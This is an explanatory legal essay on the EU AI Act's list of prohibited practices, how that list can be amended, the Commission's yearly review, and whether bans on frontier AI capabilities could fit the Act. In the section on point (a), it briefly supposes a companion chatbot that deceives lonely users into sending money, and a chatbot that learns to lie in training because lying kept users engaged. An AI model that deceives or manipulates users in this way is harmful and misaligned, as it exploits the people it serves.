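# How the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices can be amended, and whether it could take in bans on frontier AI capabilities

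## What does the AI Act prohibit, and how are the prohibitions worded?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets rules for companies that offer AI in the Union, wherever they are based, and for organisations that use AI there. Article 5 lists AI practices that are illegal throughout the Union. The list had eight entries when the Act passed, and a 2026 amendment brought it to ten. Whether it could also include bans on specific capabilities of the most advanced AI models depends partly on the amendment procedure and partly on how Article 5's prohibitions are worded.

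### The structure of the Act

The Act was adopted under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law, which must then be adopted by both the European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, which represents the governments of the Member States. The Commission published its draft in April 2021. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, recounts that the negotiators disagreed on many points, from the law's scope to its enforcement. They reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act was formally signed in June 2024.

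Smuha describes the AI Act as essentially product safety law, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four tiers. Article 5 bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. A transparency tier covers chatbots and synthetic media and mainly requires disclosure. The Act places no new obligations on other systems.

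The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, but the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in regulated products.

General-purpose AI models fall outside this scheme and are covered separately in Chapter V. The Commission's 2021 draft did not cover them. Smuha attributes their inclusion to the spread of generative AI after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Chapter V places documentation and copyright duties on developers of these models. Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models.

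The Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Article 3, in the consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. For example, the large language model behind a commercial chatbot is a general-purpose AI model, while the chatbot, with its interface and filters, is an AI system. The Act calls the chatbot a general-purpose AI system because it can serve many purposes.

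Every entry in Article 5 refers to systems rather than models. On a literal reading, a company that releases a trained model with no product around it is subject to Chapter V but not to Article 5. A company that turns the model into a system and offers it in the Union is also subject to Article 5. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the prohibitions apply to general-purpose systems as well as single-purpose ones.

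The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and in law a reference to the AI Office is a reference to the Commission. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the Member States, coordinates the national authorities and advises on how to apply the Act.

### The entries on the list

The eight original prohibitions carry the letters (a) to (h).

- Point (a), harmful manipulation, concerns systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.
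- Point (b), exploitation of vulnerabilities, concerns systems that take advantage of a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. The distortion of behaviour and the harm are the same as in point (a).
- Point (c), social scoring, concerns systems that rate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies where the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated area of life, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour.
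- Point (d), crime prediction, concerns systems that estimate a person's risk of offending solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts about a crime.
- Point (e), face scraping, concerns systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or from surveillance cameras.
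- Point (f), emotion recognition, concerns systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Point (g), biometric categorisation, concerns systems that use a person's face or other biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Labelling and filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets remains legal.
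- Point (h), real-time remote biometric identification, concerns live facial recognition and similar techniques that police use in publicly accessible spaces. There are three exceptions: searching for missing persons and certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects of serious listed offences. Each use needs authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, in advance except in urgent cases.

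The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) inserted points (ba) and (bb) after point (b). Point (ba) covers systems that generate realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person without consent, and point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The legal text has ten points, but the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices because it combines the two additions.

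### Point (a) taken apart

Point (a) is a single sentence of about ninety words that contains most of the elements used in the other entries. A hypothetical case illustrates them. A company offers a companion chatbot to users in the EU. The chatbot tells lonely users that it is a human being in financial trouble and persuades some of them to send their savings.

The prohibition begins with the forbidden act, which can be placing a system on the market, putting it into service or using it. Any one of these is a breach by itself. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a system in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. According to the European Commission, access through a website or a programming interface counts as supply, so the company placed its chatbot on the market on the day it opened the service to European users. "Putting into service" means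 supplying a system directly to a deployer (an organisation that uses the system under its own authority) for first use, or starting to use a system one has built oneself. The Act does not define "use", but the Commission reads it broadly, as covering any moment in a system's life after its release and any misuse that amounts to a prohibited practice, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it.

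The prohibited act must involve an AI system that uses a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work below the threshold of awareness. Recital 29, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions sounds and images that people cannot perceive. People may notice manipulative or deceptive techniques and still be unable to resist them. The chatbot's claim to be human is plainly deceptive.

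The technique must also have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. It must do so by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Because either the objective or the effect is enough, a prosecuting authority would not need the company's internal emails to prove its objective if it could show that users sent money because they believed the story.

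The distortion must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it, to the user, another person or a group. Recital 29 refers to harm to physical and psychological health and to financial interests, including harm that builds up over time. Sending the chatbot a year's savings would meet this threshold, but sending it the price of a coffee probably would not. Because likely harm is enough, an authority can act before anyone has lost money.

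Point (a) contains no exceptions, unlike points (d), (f), (g) and (h), but recital 29 describes some limits. Lawful psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation fall outside the ban, and advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. An authority also cannot presume an intention to distort behaviour where the distortion came from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control.

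Recital 29 states that the harm need not be intended, but Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques. A company might never instruct its chatbot to lie, yet the chatbot could learn to do so in training because lying kept users talking. The wording alone does not settle whether the company would then have deployed a purposefully deceptive technique.

The European Commission leans towards a broad reading of Article 5. In its guidelines, it gives the example of a general-purpose chatbot that may use manipulative techniques likely to cause significant harm, and says the provider should build in safeguards before the chatbot reaches the market. More generally, the Commission holds that providers must not release systems that are "reasonably likely to behave or be directly used" in a prohibited manner. This is the closest the 2024 list comes to regulating what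 a system can do, because a dangerous tendency in a general-purpose product can bring its provider within Article 5 even if nobody designed the product for manipulation.

It is unclear how far this reading can be relied on. The same guidelines advise interpreting all the prohibitions narrowly, because they interfere the most with the freedoms of others and carry the highest fines. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) also states that the guidelines are not binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

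### Purpose, effect and context

The other seven prohibitions combine the same elements in different proportions. The table sets out what each of the eight requires.

| Point | Purpose | Effect | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Manipulation | Distorting behaviour (the effect alone also suffices) | Significant harm, actual or likely | Any |
| (b) Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Distorting behaviour (the effect alone also suffices) | Significant harm, actual or likely | Any, if the person is vulnerable in one of the listed ways |
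| (c) Social scoring | Rating people over time | Unfavourable treatment | An unrelated area of life, unless the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate |
| (d) Crime prediction | Predicting whether an individual will offend | None | Any |
| (e) Face scraping | Building or expanding a facial recognition database | None | Any, if the images come from the internet or surveillance cameras |
| (f) Emotion recognition | Inferring emotions | None | Workplaces and education |
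| (g) Biometric categorisation | Inferring listed sensitive traits | None | Any |
| (h) Real-time biometric identification | Law enforcement | None | Publicly accessible spaces |

Only points (a), (b) and (c) require a bad result. From point (d) onwards, the prohibitions depend on the system's purpose, and an authority does not have to prove harm. In points (d) to (g), putting a system into service is illegal only where someone does so "for this specific purpose". Point (h) prohibits only the use of a system, so a company that sells live facial recognition to a police force does not breach it, but the police force may breach it by using the system.

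Context matters most in point (f). A supermarket that analyses its customers' faces for signs of frustration is running a high-risk system, which the AI Act allows under conditions, though data protection law may still prevent this. If the supermarket uses the same cameras and software on its cashiers, it breaks Article 5.

The provider of a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions often cannot know whether a customer will use it on employees. The European Commission accepts this, and for prohibitions tied to a very specific purpose it expects providers to rely mainly on terms of use and clear instructions, and to act when they learn of misuse. The deployer therefore bears far more of the responsibility than under point (a), where the provider controls how its chatbot talks to people.

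### Why these practices, and who enforces the list

According to Recital 28, AI can provide powerful new tools for "manipulative, exploitative and social control practices", and the Act prohibits such practices because they contradict the Union's values of human dignity, freedom, equality, democracy and the rule of law. They also contradict fundamental rights in the EU Charter, including non-discrimination, data protection, privacy and the rights of the child.

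The recitals on individual prohibitions, which Smuha reproduces, give similar reasons. According to them, predicting crime from personality conflicts with the presumption of innocence, because people should answer for what they have done. Scraping faces adds to a feeling of mass surveillance, and live identification in the street may discourage people from joining a demonstration. The recitals also express serious doubts about the scientific basis of emotion recognition.

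Almost all of this concerns what people in positions of power, such as police, employers or companies, might do to individuals with AI. The reasons in recital 28 do not include large-scale physical danger, such as help with building a weapon or an attack on a power grid. The European Commission's overview page describes the prohibited tier more broadly, as covering systems that are a clear threat to people's "safety, livelihoods and rights". But a web page has no legal standing, whereas courts use recitals to interpret a regulation's articles. In the Act, large-scale dangers to public health and public security appear in the definition of systemic risk, which is part of the rules on models.

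Breaches of Article 5 carry the highest fines in the Act. A company faces up to EUR 35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is the higher one when turnover exceeds EUR 500 million. Each Member State decides whether and how far to fine its own public bodies. The maximum for EU institutions is EUR 1.5 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which work within the EU's existing system of product controls, are the main enforcers of the prohibitions. The European Data Protection Supervisor has the same role for the EU's own institutions. Authorities can open a case themselves or respond to a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file. If a case has effects beyond one country, the national authority must inform the Commission and the other Member States. The Commission then decides, under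 a Union safeguard procedure, whether the system is a prohibited practice.

The AI Office also enforces the prohibitions for some systems, which are specified in Article 75 of the Act, as revised by the 2026 amendment. The main category is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, such as the chatbots that large AI developers run on their own models. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the AI Office both enforce the new prohibitions on sexual material, and that the Commission offers a dedicated complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit. People can also go directly to court. The AI Office's role matters for frontier AI because the office also supervises the most capable models, and it enforces the prohibitions for many of the products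 that run on them.

### Four kinds of ban

Legislators could address the same danger with prohibitions that differ widely in scope. The four invented examples below all concern an AI that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The category names do not come from the Act.

A use ban depends on what a system is for or what someone does with it. For example, a rule could forbid using an AI system to break into a hospital's network. A company could still sell a system capable of this, provided it did not offer it for that purpose, and a security firm could use the system to test its own defences.

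A capability-linked ban depends on what a system or model can do, whatever its stated purpose. Such a ban can be conditional or absolute. A conditional ban could, for example, prohibit placing on the market a system that can break into well-defended networks unless safeguards reliably prevent customers from using it that way. The provider could comply by improving the safeguards, without removing the capability. An absolute ban would prohibit placing such a system on the market however good its safeguards are.

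A development ban would take effect earlier than the other three bans, which apply when someone supplies or uses the AI. It would forbid a company to train a model that it expects to acquire this skill, even if the model never left the company's own computers. The Act's rules generally begin at supply or use too, because it exempts research and development before release.

The eight original entries in Article 5 are all use bans. Points (a) and (b) fit that label least well, because a provider can breach them through an effect it did not intend. But a breach still depends on what the system does to people or is likely to do to them, so a chatbot that is skilled at conning people but has no tendency to do so breaches neither point.

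## Why does adding a prohibition take a new law?

The European Commission enforces parts of Article 5 and publishes guidelines on all of it, but it cannot change the list of prohibited practices. It can amend Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, by delegated act, which is a measure that amends or supplements a law under powers Parliament and the Council have given the Commission. Adding a prohibition, however, requires Parliament and the Council to adopt an amending law. The Commission acknowledges this in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first of its yearly assessments of the two lists. If an assessment shows that Article 5 needs changing, the Commission can only send its findings to Parliament and the Council and consider proposing a law.

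### Two lists, two procedures

Annex III covers eight areas, including access to essential services, where it already lists AI that prices life and health insurance. Suppose the Commission learns that AI pricing is also shutting people out of home insurance.

Article 7, in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, sets two conditions for adding this use. It must fall within one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of uses already in the annex. When comparing the risks, the Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including the harm already documented, whether those affected can realistically opt out, how reversible a bad outcome is, and whether other EU law already offers a remedy. The Commission accepts that neither a technology's novelty nor public concern about it would be enough.

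If home insurance passes, the Commission consults experts from each Member State, adopts the delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council. They then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act alone. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to do so, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which takes account of population as well as the number of governments. If neither objects, the change becomes law without a vote in either institution.

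Suppose the Commission wants to stop supermarkets from reading their customers' emotions. It cannot add shops on its own to point (f) of Article 5, which already covers workplaces and education. However strong its evidence, it would have to propose an amending regulation and persuade both Parliament and the Council to adopt it, even though the change would take only a few words.

The Commission also cannot remove an existing prohibition on its own. It can remove a use from Annex III once the use no longer poses a significant risk, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. But if a future Commission found the ban on live facial recognition too strict for the police, for example, loosening it would take a new law.

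### The powers in Article 97

The Act gives the Commission delegated powers in ten articles, and Article 97 gathers them in one list.

| Provision | What the Commission can change or specify |
|---|---|
| Article 2(13), added in 2026 | Which high-risk duties give way to equivalent rules in other EU product laws |
| Article 6(6) and (7) | The conditions under which a system in Annex III escapes the high-risk rules |
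| Article 7(1) and (3) | The uses in Annex III |
| Article 11(3) | The contents of a high-risk system's technical documentation |
| Article 30(2), added in 2026 | The codes that define which AI systems a testing body may assess |
| Article 43(5) and (6) | The procedures for checking that high-risk systems comply |
| Article 47(5) | The contents of the provider's declaration of conformity |
| Articles 51(3) and 52(4) | The thresholds and criteria for identifying models with systemic risk |
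| Article 53(5) and (6) | The documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep |

Article 97's list of the Commission's powers includes none over the prohibitions in Article 5. This is unlikely to be an oversight, because the European Parliament and Council revised the list in July 2026, replacing the three paragraphs that name the powers and adding two new ones. In the same regulation, they added the two prohibitions on sexual material to Article 5 themselves.

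They also kept control over the powers they did grant. The older powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, and the two new ones for five years from 27 July 2026. Each period renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the period ends, and either institution can revoke a power at any time.

Whether the Commission can amend a provision of the Act depends on what the provision governs, not on whether it is in an article or an annex. Parliament and the Council kept for themselves the power to change anything that determines the scope of a prohibition. The Commission can add, modify or delete the exemptions in Article 6(3), even though they are in the body of the Act, because they only exempt some Annex III systems from the high-risk rules, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Annex II lists the offences for which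 police may use live facial recognition to find a suspect. No delegated power covers that annex, so adding even one offence would also take legislation.

### What the treaty reserves for legislation

Parliament and the Council were not entirely free to let the Commission add prohibitions, because an EU treaty limits the powers they can delegate. Under Article 290 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), a law may let the Commission supplement or amend only "certain non-essential elements" of that law, and it must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Only the legislature can decide the essential elements of an area.

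The treaty does not define "essential". The Court of Justice of the European Union considered its meaning in 2012 in Case C-355/10, *Parliament v Council*, which concerned the interception of migrants at sea. The Schengen Borders Code, the EU law on crossing its external borders, allowed additional measures on border surveillance, provided that they only supplemented non-essential elements of the Code. In 2010 the Council used this clause to adopt rules for sea operations coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. The rules let border guards order a ship to change course outside territorial waters. Unless the operational plan provided otherwise, guards were to give priority to landing the people on board in the country the ship had sailed from. Parliament asked the Court to annul the Council's decision, arguing that its content belonged in legislation.

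The Council replied that the legislature can decide for itself which parts of a law are essential and how much to delegate. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)*, which holds that provisions cannot be delegated if adopting them requires political choices that fall within the legislature's responsibilities. Whether an element is essential depends on objective factors that judges can review, and on the characteristics of the field concerned.

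The Court noted that the Code described the guards' surveillance duties only in the abstract. It also found that the new powers could interfere with people's fundamental rights so much that the legislature had to be involved (quoted on the migration law blog Migrants at Sea). It annulled the whole decision.

The Council also argued that Parliament had lost its right to challenge the decision by not vetoing it when it could have. The Court disagreed, holding that parliamentary scrutiny cannot replace review by a court. Parliament's failure to object would therefore not make a delegated act valid if the act exceeded the Commission's delegated powers.

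The judgment concerned an older procedure than the one in Article 290, but both are limited to non-essential elements. Applied to Article 5, its reasoning strongly suggests that adding a prohibition requires legislation. Adding shops to point (f) would mean deciding whether a customer's privacy outweighs a shopkeeper's commercial interests, and whether to make an exception for security staff looking for signs of aggression. These are political choices, like the legislature's decision to ban emotion recognition at work but leave it legal in shops.

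A ban also affects fundamental rights. It protects the people a system would manipulate, rate or watch, but it restricts the provider's freedom to conduct a business and sometimes other people's freedom of expression or research. A ban may force a company to withdraw a product, whereas a high-risk classification adds costs but leaves the product legal.

The Act gives the Commission little guidance on which practices to prohibit. Article 7 sets out the criteria for Annex III, but the European Commission explains that it had to infer criteria for Article 5 from the rationale of the legislation. If the Commission had the power to amend the prohibitions, it would therefore have to decide for itself what makes a practice bad enough to ban, which is close to the decision that the Court reserves for the legislature.

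Some changes to Article 5 would not raise this problem. Point (e) covers the scraping of facial images only from the internet or surveillance cameras. If companies began scraping them from dashboard cameras, adding that source would arguably be a detail, since the legislature has already condemned the practice. The treaty might allow the Commission to make this change, but the Act would have to grant that power explicitly, and it does not.

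### Bans that the Commission can extend

The EU legislature can delegate the power to add prohibitions, including very burdensome ones, as it has in other laws. Directive (EU) 2017/2103 covers new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that chemists design or market to stay ahead of existing bans. It changed the EU's definition of "drug" in criminal law so that the Commission can add substances to an annex by delegated act. Member States then have six months to apply their criminal penalties for drug trafficking to the new substance. The Commission added isotonitazene, a synthetic opioid, this way in 2020.

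The legislature had settled the main questions in advance. The EU's drugs agency must first assess the risks. The Commission then considers whether use of the substance is significant or could spread across the Union, and whether the harm to health is life-threatening, which under the directive includes death, severe disease and severe physical or mental impairment. It must also consider whether the social harm is severe, for example because the substance leads to violence or brings organised crime large profits.

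The EU's chemicals regulation, known as REACH, works similarly. Annex XVII lists substances that companies may not make, sell or use, or may make, sell or use only under certain conditions. The Commission can add a restriction when a substance poses an unacceptable risk to human health or the environment that needs EU-wide action. A Member State or the European Chemicals Agency prepares the case, and two expert committees give opinions, one on the risk and one on the economic and social effects. The Commission must take these effects into account, including whether alternatives exist. Parliament and the Council can veto the restriction. The Commission used this procedure in 2023 to restrict microplastics, which affected products from loose glitter to the infill of artificial sports pitches.

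These examples weaken the claim that a ban is always an essential element. Adding a drug can expose people to prison, which no entry in Article 5 does by itself, and the microplastics restriction imposed large costs on several industries. But in both laws the legislature had already decided what kinds of things the Commission may ban and what kinds of harm justify a ban. Experts can then determine, largely by measurement, whether a particular substance meets those criteria.

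The Article 5 list is harder to fit into this model. A laboratory can measure how toxic a substance is, but no comparable measurement can show that social scoring violates human dignity. The existing entries also have little in common beyond the values they protect, so a general criterion for adding more would have to be very broad. A clause that let the Commission ban any AI practice contrary to the Union's values would probably fail the Court's test, because it would leave the political choice to the Commission.

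The treaty might have allowed a narrower power. For example, the legislature could have let the Commission extend point (f) to other settings where people depend on whoever is watching them and cannot realistically refuse. This would have needed criteria as detailed as those in Article 7, and the Court has never ruled on such a clause for AI. The rule that every change to Article 5 takes legislation therefore goes further than the treaty requires, although the treaty would probably have required legislation for most new prohibitions anyway. A ban on a measurable capability would resemble the drugs law more closely than most current prohibitions do, since experts could test a model for that capability. But the legislature would still first have to decide which capabilities are intolerable, and at what level.

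### How Article 5 entered the review clause

Article 84 of the Commission's 2021 proposal, the review clause, would have required the Commission to assess every year whether Annex III needed amending. The clause did not mention the prohibitions. The Commission would also have had to report on the whole regulation every few years and propose amendments where necessary, but nothing required it to regularly consider whether to ban other practices.

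In November 2021, European Digital Rights (a network of digital rights organisations) and more than a hundred other civil society groups objected to this difference in a joint statement on the proposal. They pointed out that the Commission could update the high-risk list but not the list of prohibited practices, and asked for the mechanism proposed for high-risk systems to cover the prohibitions too.

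Parliament took up part of this demand. The position it adopted in June 2023 extended the yearly assessment to Article 5 and to the list of systems with transparency duties. The Commission would have had to examine the prohibitions more often, but changing them would still have taken a law, because Parliament did not ask for a delegated power over them.

The negotiations left this arrangement largely unchanged. In a later draft, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 84*, the yearly assessment covers Annex III and Article 5, while the transparency list is reviewed every four years instead. Under the draft, the Commission must also propose amendments "if necessary", taking account of technological developments and the effects of AI on health, safety and fundamental rights.

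The draft requires the Commission to assess both lists every year "until the end of the period of the delegation of power". This limit makes sense for Annex III, because the Commission has less reason to check the annex every year once it loses its delegated power. But the delegation never covered Article 5, so the negotiators seem to have added the prohibitions to a sentence written for Annex III. The phrase remains in Article 112(1) of the final text, so if Parliament or the Council refused to renew the Commission's delegated powers, the duty to review the prohibitions every year would also end.

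The campaigners therefore got a regular review but not the quick procedure for acting on it. The European Commission describes the Act as "flexible and future-proof". This is fair for the high-risk list, but the prohibitions can be changed only through the ordinary legislative procedure.

### What can change without legislation

National laws can change how well people are protected without any change to Article 5, so protection can differ from country to country. Police may use live facial recognition under the exceptions in point (h) only if their country's law authorises it, and each country can allow all, some or none of those exceptions. Countries can also pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification in general. Article 2(11) allows national laws that protect workers more strongly against their employers' use of AI.

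The Commission can also respond to a harmful practice by adding it to Annex III. The practice would then remain legal, subject to conditions that do not apply until December 2027. The Commission can only add practices that fall within Annex III's eight areas, because it cannot add a new area by delegated act.

The Commission's main tool for the prohibitions themselves is guidelines. Article 96 requires it to issue them, to involve the AI Board and to take due account of the state of the art in AI. The Commission can update the guidelines on its own initiative, or when a Member State or the AI Office asks. Parliament and the Council don't vote on them, so an update could take far less time than amending the Act.

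The Commission published its first guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025, two days after the prohibitions began to apply. They show that interpretation can extend what a prohibition requires in practice, especially for general-purpose systems. Article 5(1)(a) contains no express duty to build safeguards into a chatbot, but the Commission expects them where providers can reasonably foresee manipulative behaviour or misuse and the measures are feasible and proportionate. A provider that follows this advice will treat point (a) as a reason to test and restrict its product before release.

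The Commission's guidelines have some indirect legal weight. Article 99(1) requires Member States to take them into account when they lay down and apply penalties. A national authority is also likely to start from the Commission's reading, and a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

But guidelines can only interpret existing prohibitions. The Commission could use them to explain what counts as a workplace under point (f), and perhaps to say that a delivery driver's van is one. It could not use them to extend the ban to a supermarket's customers, because no reasonable reading of "workplace" covers people who are there to shop.

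Parliament and the Council evidently saw this limit in 2026. The Commission had already advised providers to guard against foreseeable misuse, but in their recitals they still referred to an urgent need for an explicit prohibition on "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. Parliament and the Council also wanted to clarify the scope of providers' and deployers' obligations.

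The guidelines are not binding. If an authority fined a company for a practice that appeared in the guidelines but not in Article 5, the company could challenge the fine in court, and the judges would decide the case on the wording of the Act.

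## What does the yearly review require, and what did the first one find?

Guidelines cannot extend the list of prohibitions, but the Commission must assess every year whether Parliament and the Council should extend it. It published its first assessment, COM(2026) 234, on 20 May 2026. The Commission found one potential gap, concerning AI that generates sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, and thought it too early to judge most other practices. It sorted the evidence in a way that took little account of dangers that have not yet caused harm, and many frontier risks are first identified at that stage.

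### What Article 112 requires

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 112* requires an assessment of Article 5 and Annex III every year, even when little has changed.

The yearly review covers only these two lists. Chapter V, which regulates general-purpose models, falls under a broader evaluation of the whole Act, due by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. If the rules on frontier models proved too weak, the yearly review would address this only if someone presented it as a missing prohibition.

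Under paragraph 9, the Commission must take into account the positions and findings of the AI Board, Parliament, the Council and "other relevant bodies or sources", a phrase wide enough to include independent scientists, campaign groups and databases of AI incidents. The Commission need not follow any of them, so a majority of governments on the AI Board can neither force it to recommend a ban nor prevent it from doing so. Paragraph 8 requires the Board, the Member States and national authorities to give the Commission information on request, but it places no such duty on AI companies.

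Paragraph 11 requires the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels and adding new systems to the lists. The Act doesn't define "objective" or "participative". The methodology must follow the criteria in the relevant articles, but only one of the two lists, Annex III, has criteria.

The Commission must report every year, but paragraph 10 requires it to propose amendments only "if necessary", and the Commission judges what is necessary. If it declared a new prohibition necessary and then proposed nothing, it would probably breach paragraph 10. It can avoid this by calling a gap "potential" and promising further analysis.

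The Act requires the Commission to publish its broader evaluations, but only to send its yearly findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission published the first yearly assessment anyway and has promised to publish the next.

### How long the duty lasts

The Commission must carry out the yearly review for as long as it holds its delegated powers. The first five-year term of the original powers, including the power over Annex III, ends in mid-2029. The Commission must report on these powers at least nine months earlier, by about the start of November 2028. Parliament and the Council then have until about the start of May 2029 to oppose an extension. If neither does, the powers and the yearly review continue until 2034.

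If either institution opposed the extension, the yearly duty would end too, even if its reasons had nothing to do with Article 5. For example, Parliament might object to how the Commission had removed uses from Annex III, and end the yearly check on the prohibitions as a side effect. The four-yearly evaluation of the whole Act would continue, and the Commission could still propose a new prohibition at any time.

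The 2026 amendment made it less clear when the yearly review duty ends. The European Parliament and Council gave the two new delegated powers a separate period, ending in July 2031, but did not change Article 112(1), which still refers to "the period". That phrase more naturally means the original period, because it covers the power over Annex III. On a more literal reading, the yearly duty would last until at least July 2031, even if Parliament or the Council let the original powers lapse in 2029.

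### What happens when a review is late

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the first yearly assessment seemed due around August 2025. In June of that year, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* that the Commission had postponed it to the autumn because work on the rules for general-purpose models was more urgent. No report appeared that autumn. In March 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed the August 2025 deadline and expected to finish in April. It published the assessment on 20 May 2026, more than nine months after the Act's first anniversary.

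The wording of Article 112(1) supports a 2025 deadline for the first review, because it counts the years from the Act's entry into force. The European Commission also accepts that monitoring starts before some of the rules apply, and it treats the next assessment as due in 2026, which makes sense only if the first belonged to 2025. The Commission could still have argued that it was not late. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 112* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the article applies, following Article 113, which sets the dates for different parts of the Act. On this reading, the Commission had no enforceable duty to review anything in 2025.

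Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a court action when the Commission fails to do something that EU law requires. Parliament, the Council or a Member State would first have to call on the Commission to produce the assessment. If the Commission did not define its position within two months, the claimant would have another two months to bring the case. Private parties can use Article 265 only when an institution has failed to address an act to them. The yearly findings go to Parliament and the Council, so a campaign group would almost certainly have no standing.

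Sweden used this procedure successfully against the Commission over hormone-disrupting chemicals. An EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first had to assess the economic impact. The EU's General Court ruled in December 2015 that the deadline was binding and that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission adopted criteria for biocides in 2017.

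A similar case about the yearly review would probably achieve little. The Commission might well publish the late assessment before the judgment, since it would only have to publish its findings to comply. The claimant also could not obtain a new prohibition this way, because a court would be very reluctant to decide for the Commission that a ban was "necessary". Political pressure is likely to work faster. Bertuzzi reports that the Commission explained its position on sexual deepfakes in a letter to the MEP Sergey Lagodinsky two months before it published the assessment.

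### Two conditions for a new prohibition

The Commission derived its criteria for Article 5 from recital 28, which gives the reasons for the existing prohibitions, and from Article 5(8), which leaves prohibitions in other EU laws intact. The Commission concluded that it would see a need to review the list only if at least two conditions were both met:

- A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or the rights in the EU Charter, and the current list does not cover it.
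- Other EU legislation leaves a gap that makes it necessary to review the prohibitions.

The Commission also expects "substantial evidence", and the practice must be especially harmful and abusive. Ordinary interference with a right is not enough, since many high-risk systems interfere with rights and remain legal.

The Commission applied the conditions to dark patterns, which are interfaces that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Several people and organisations had asked it to look at AI systems that enable dark patterns and addictive design. It replied that points (a) and (b) of Article 5 already cover the most harmful cases. The EU's unfair commercial practices directive and its law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act, may also cover other cases, whether or not they involve AI. The Commission therefore saw no need for a new prohibition, but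 it will keep watching the practice.

The condition about other legislation leaves the Commission the most room for judgement. The Commission concedes that other laws approach a problem from different angles and with different means of enforcement, so they may not cover the whole risk. Citing an existing law is therefore not enough, because someone still has to decide whether that law works well enough.

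The Commission was not entirely consistent on sexual deepfakes. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes does not convince* describes how Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, answered four MEPs while the institutions were still debating a ban. She said existing legislation, starting with the Digital Services Act, was enough to ensure a degree of compliance. Yet the Commission recorded a potential gap in its assessment of May 2026.

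Both conditions would cause problems for a proposed ban on a frontier capability. The Commission looks for harmful "practices", while a capability is something a system could do even if nobody has used it that way. The emphasis on values and rights is less of an obstacle, because the Charter includes the right to life, and an AI that helped someone build a biological weapon would threaten that right. But the Commission also set aside many suggested prohibitions because the AI Act's high-risk or transparency rules already dealt with them, and it could do the same with a frontier danger that Chapter V covers.

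### What governments and the public said

For its first assessment, the Commission consulted the Member States, ran a public consultation and analysed reports of AI incidents. It questioned the Member States through four subgroups of the AI Board in May and June 2025. The subgroup on prohibitions met on 13 May, just over three months after the prohibitions began to apply.

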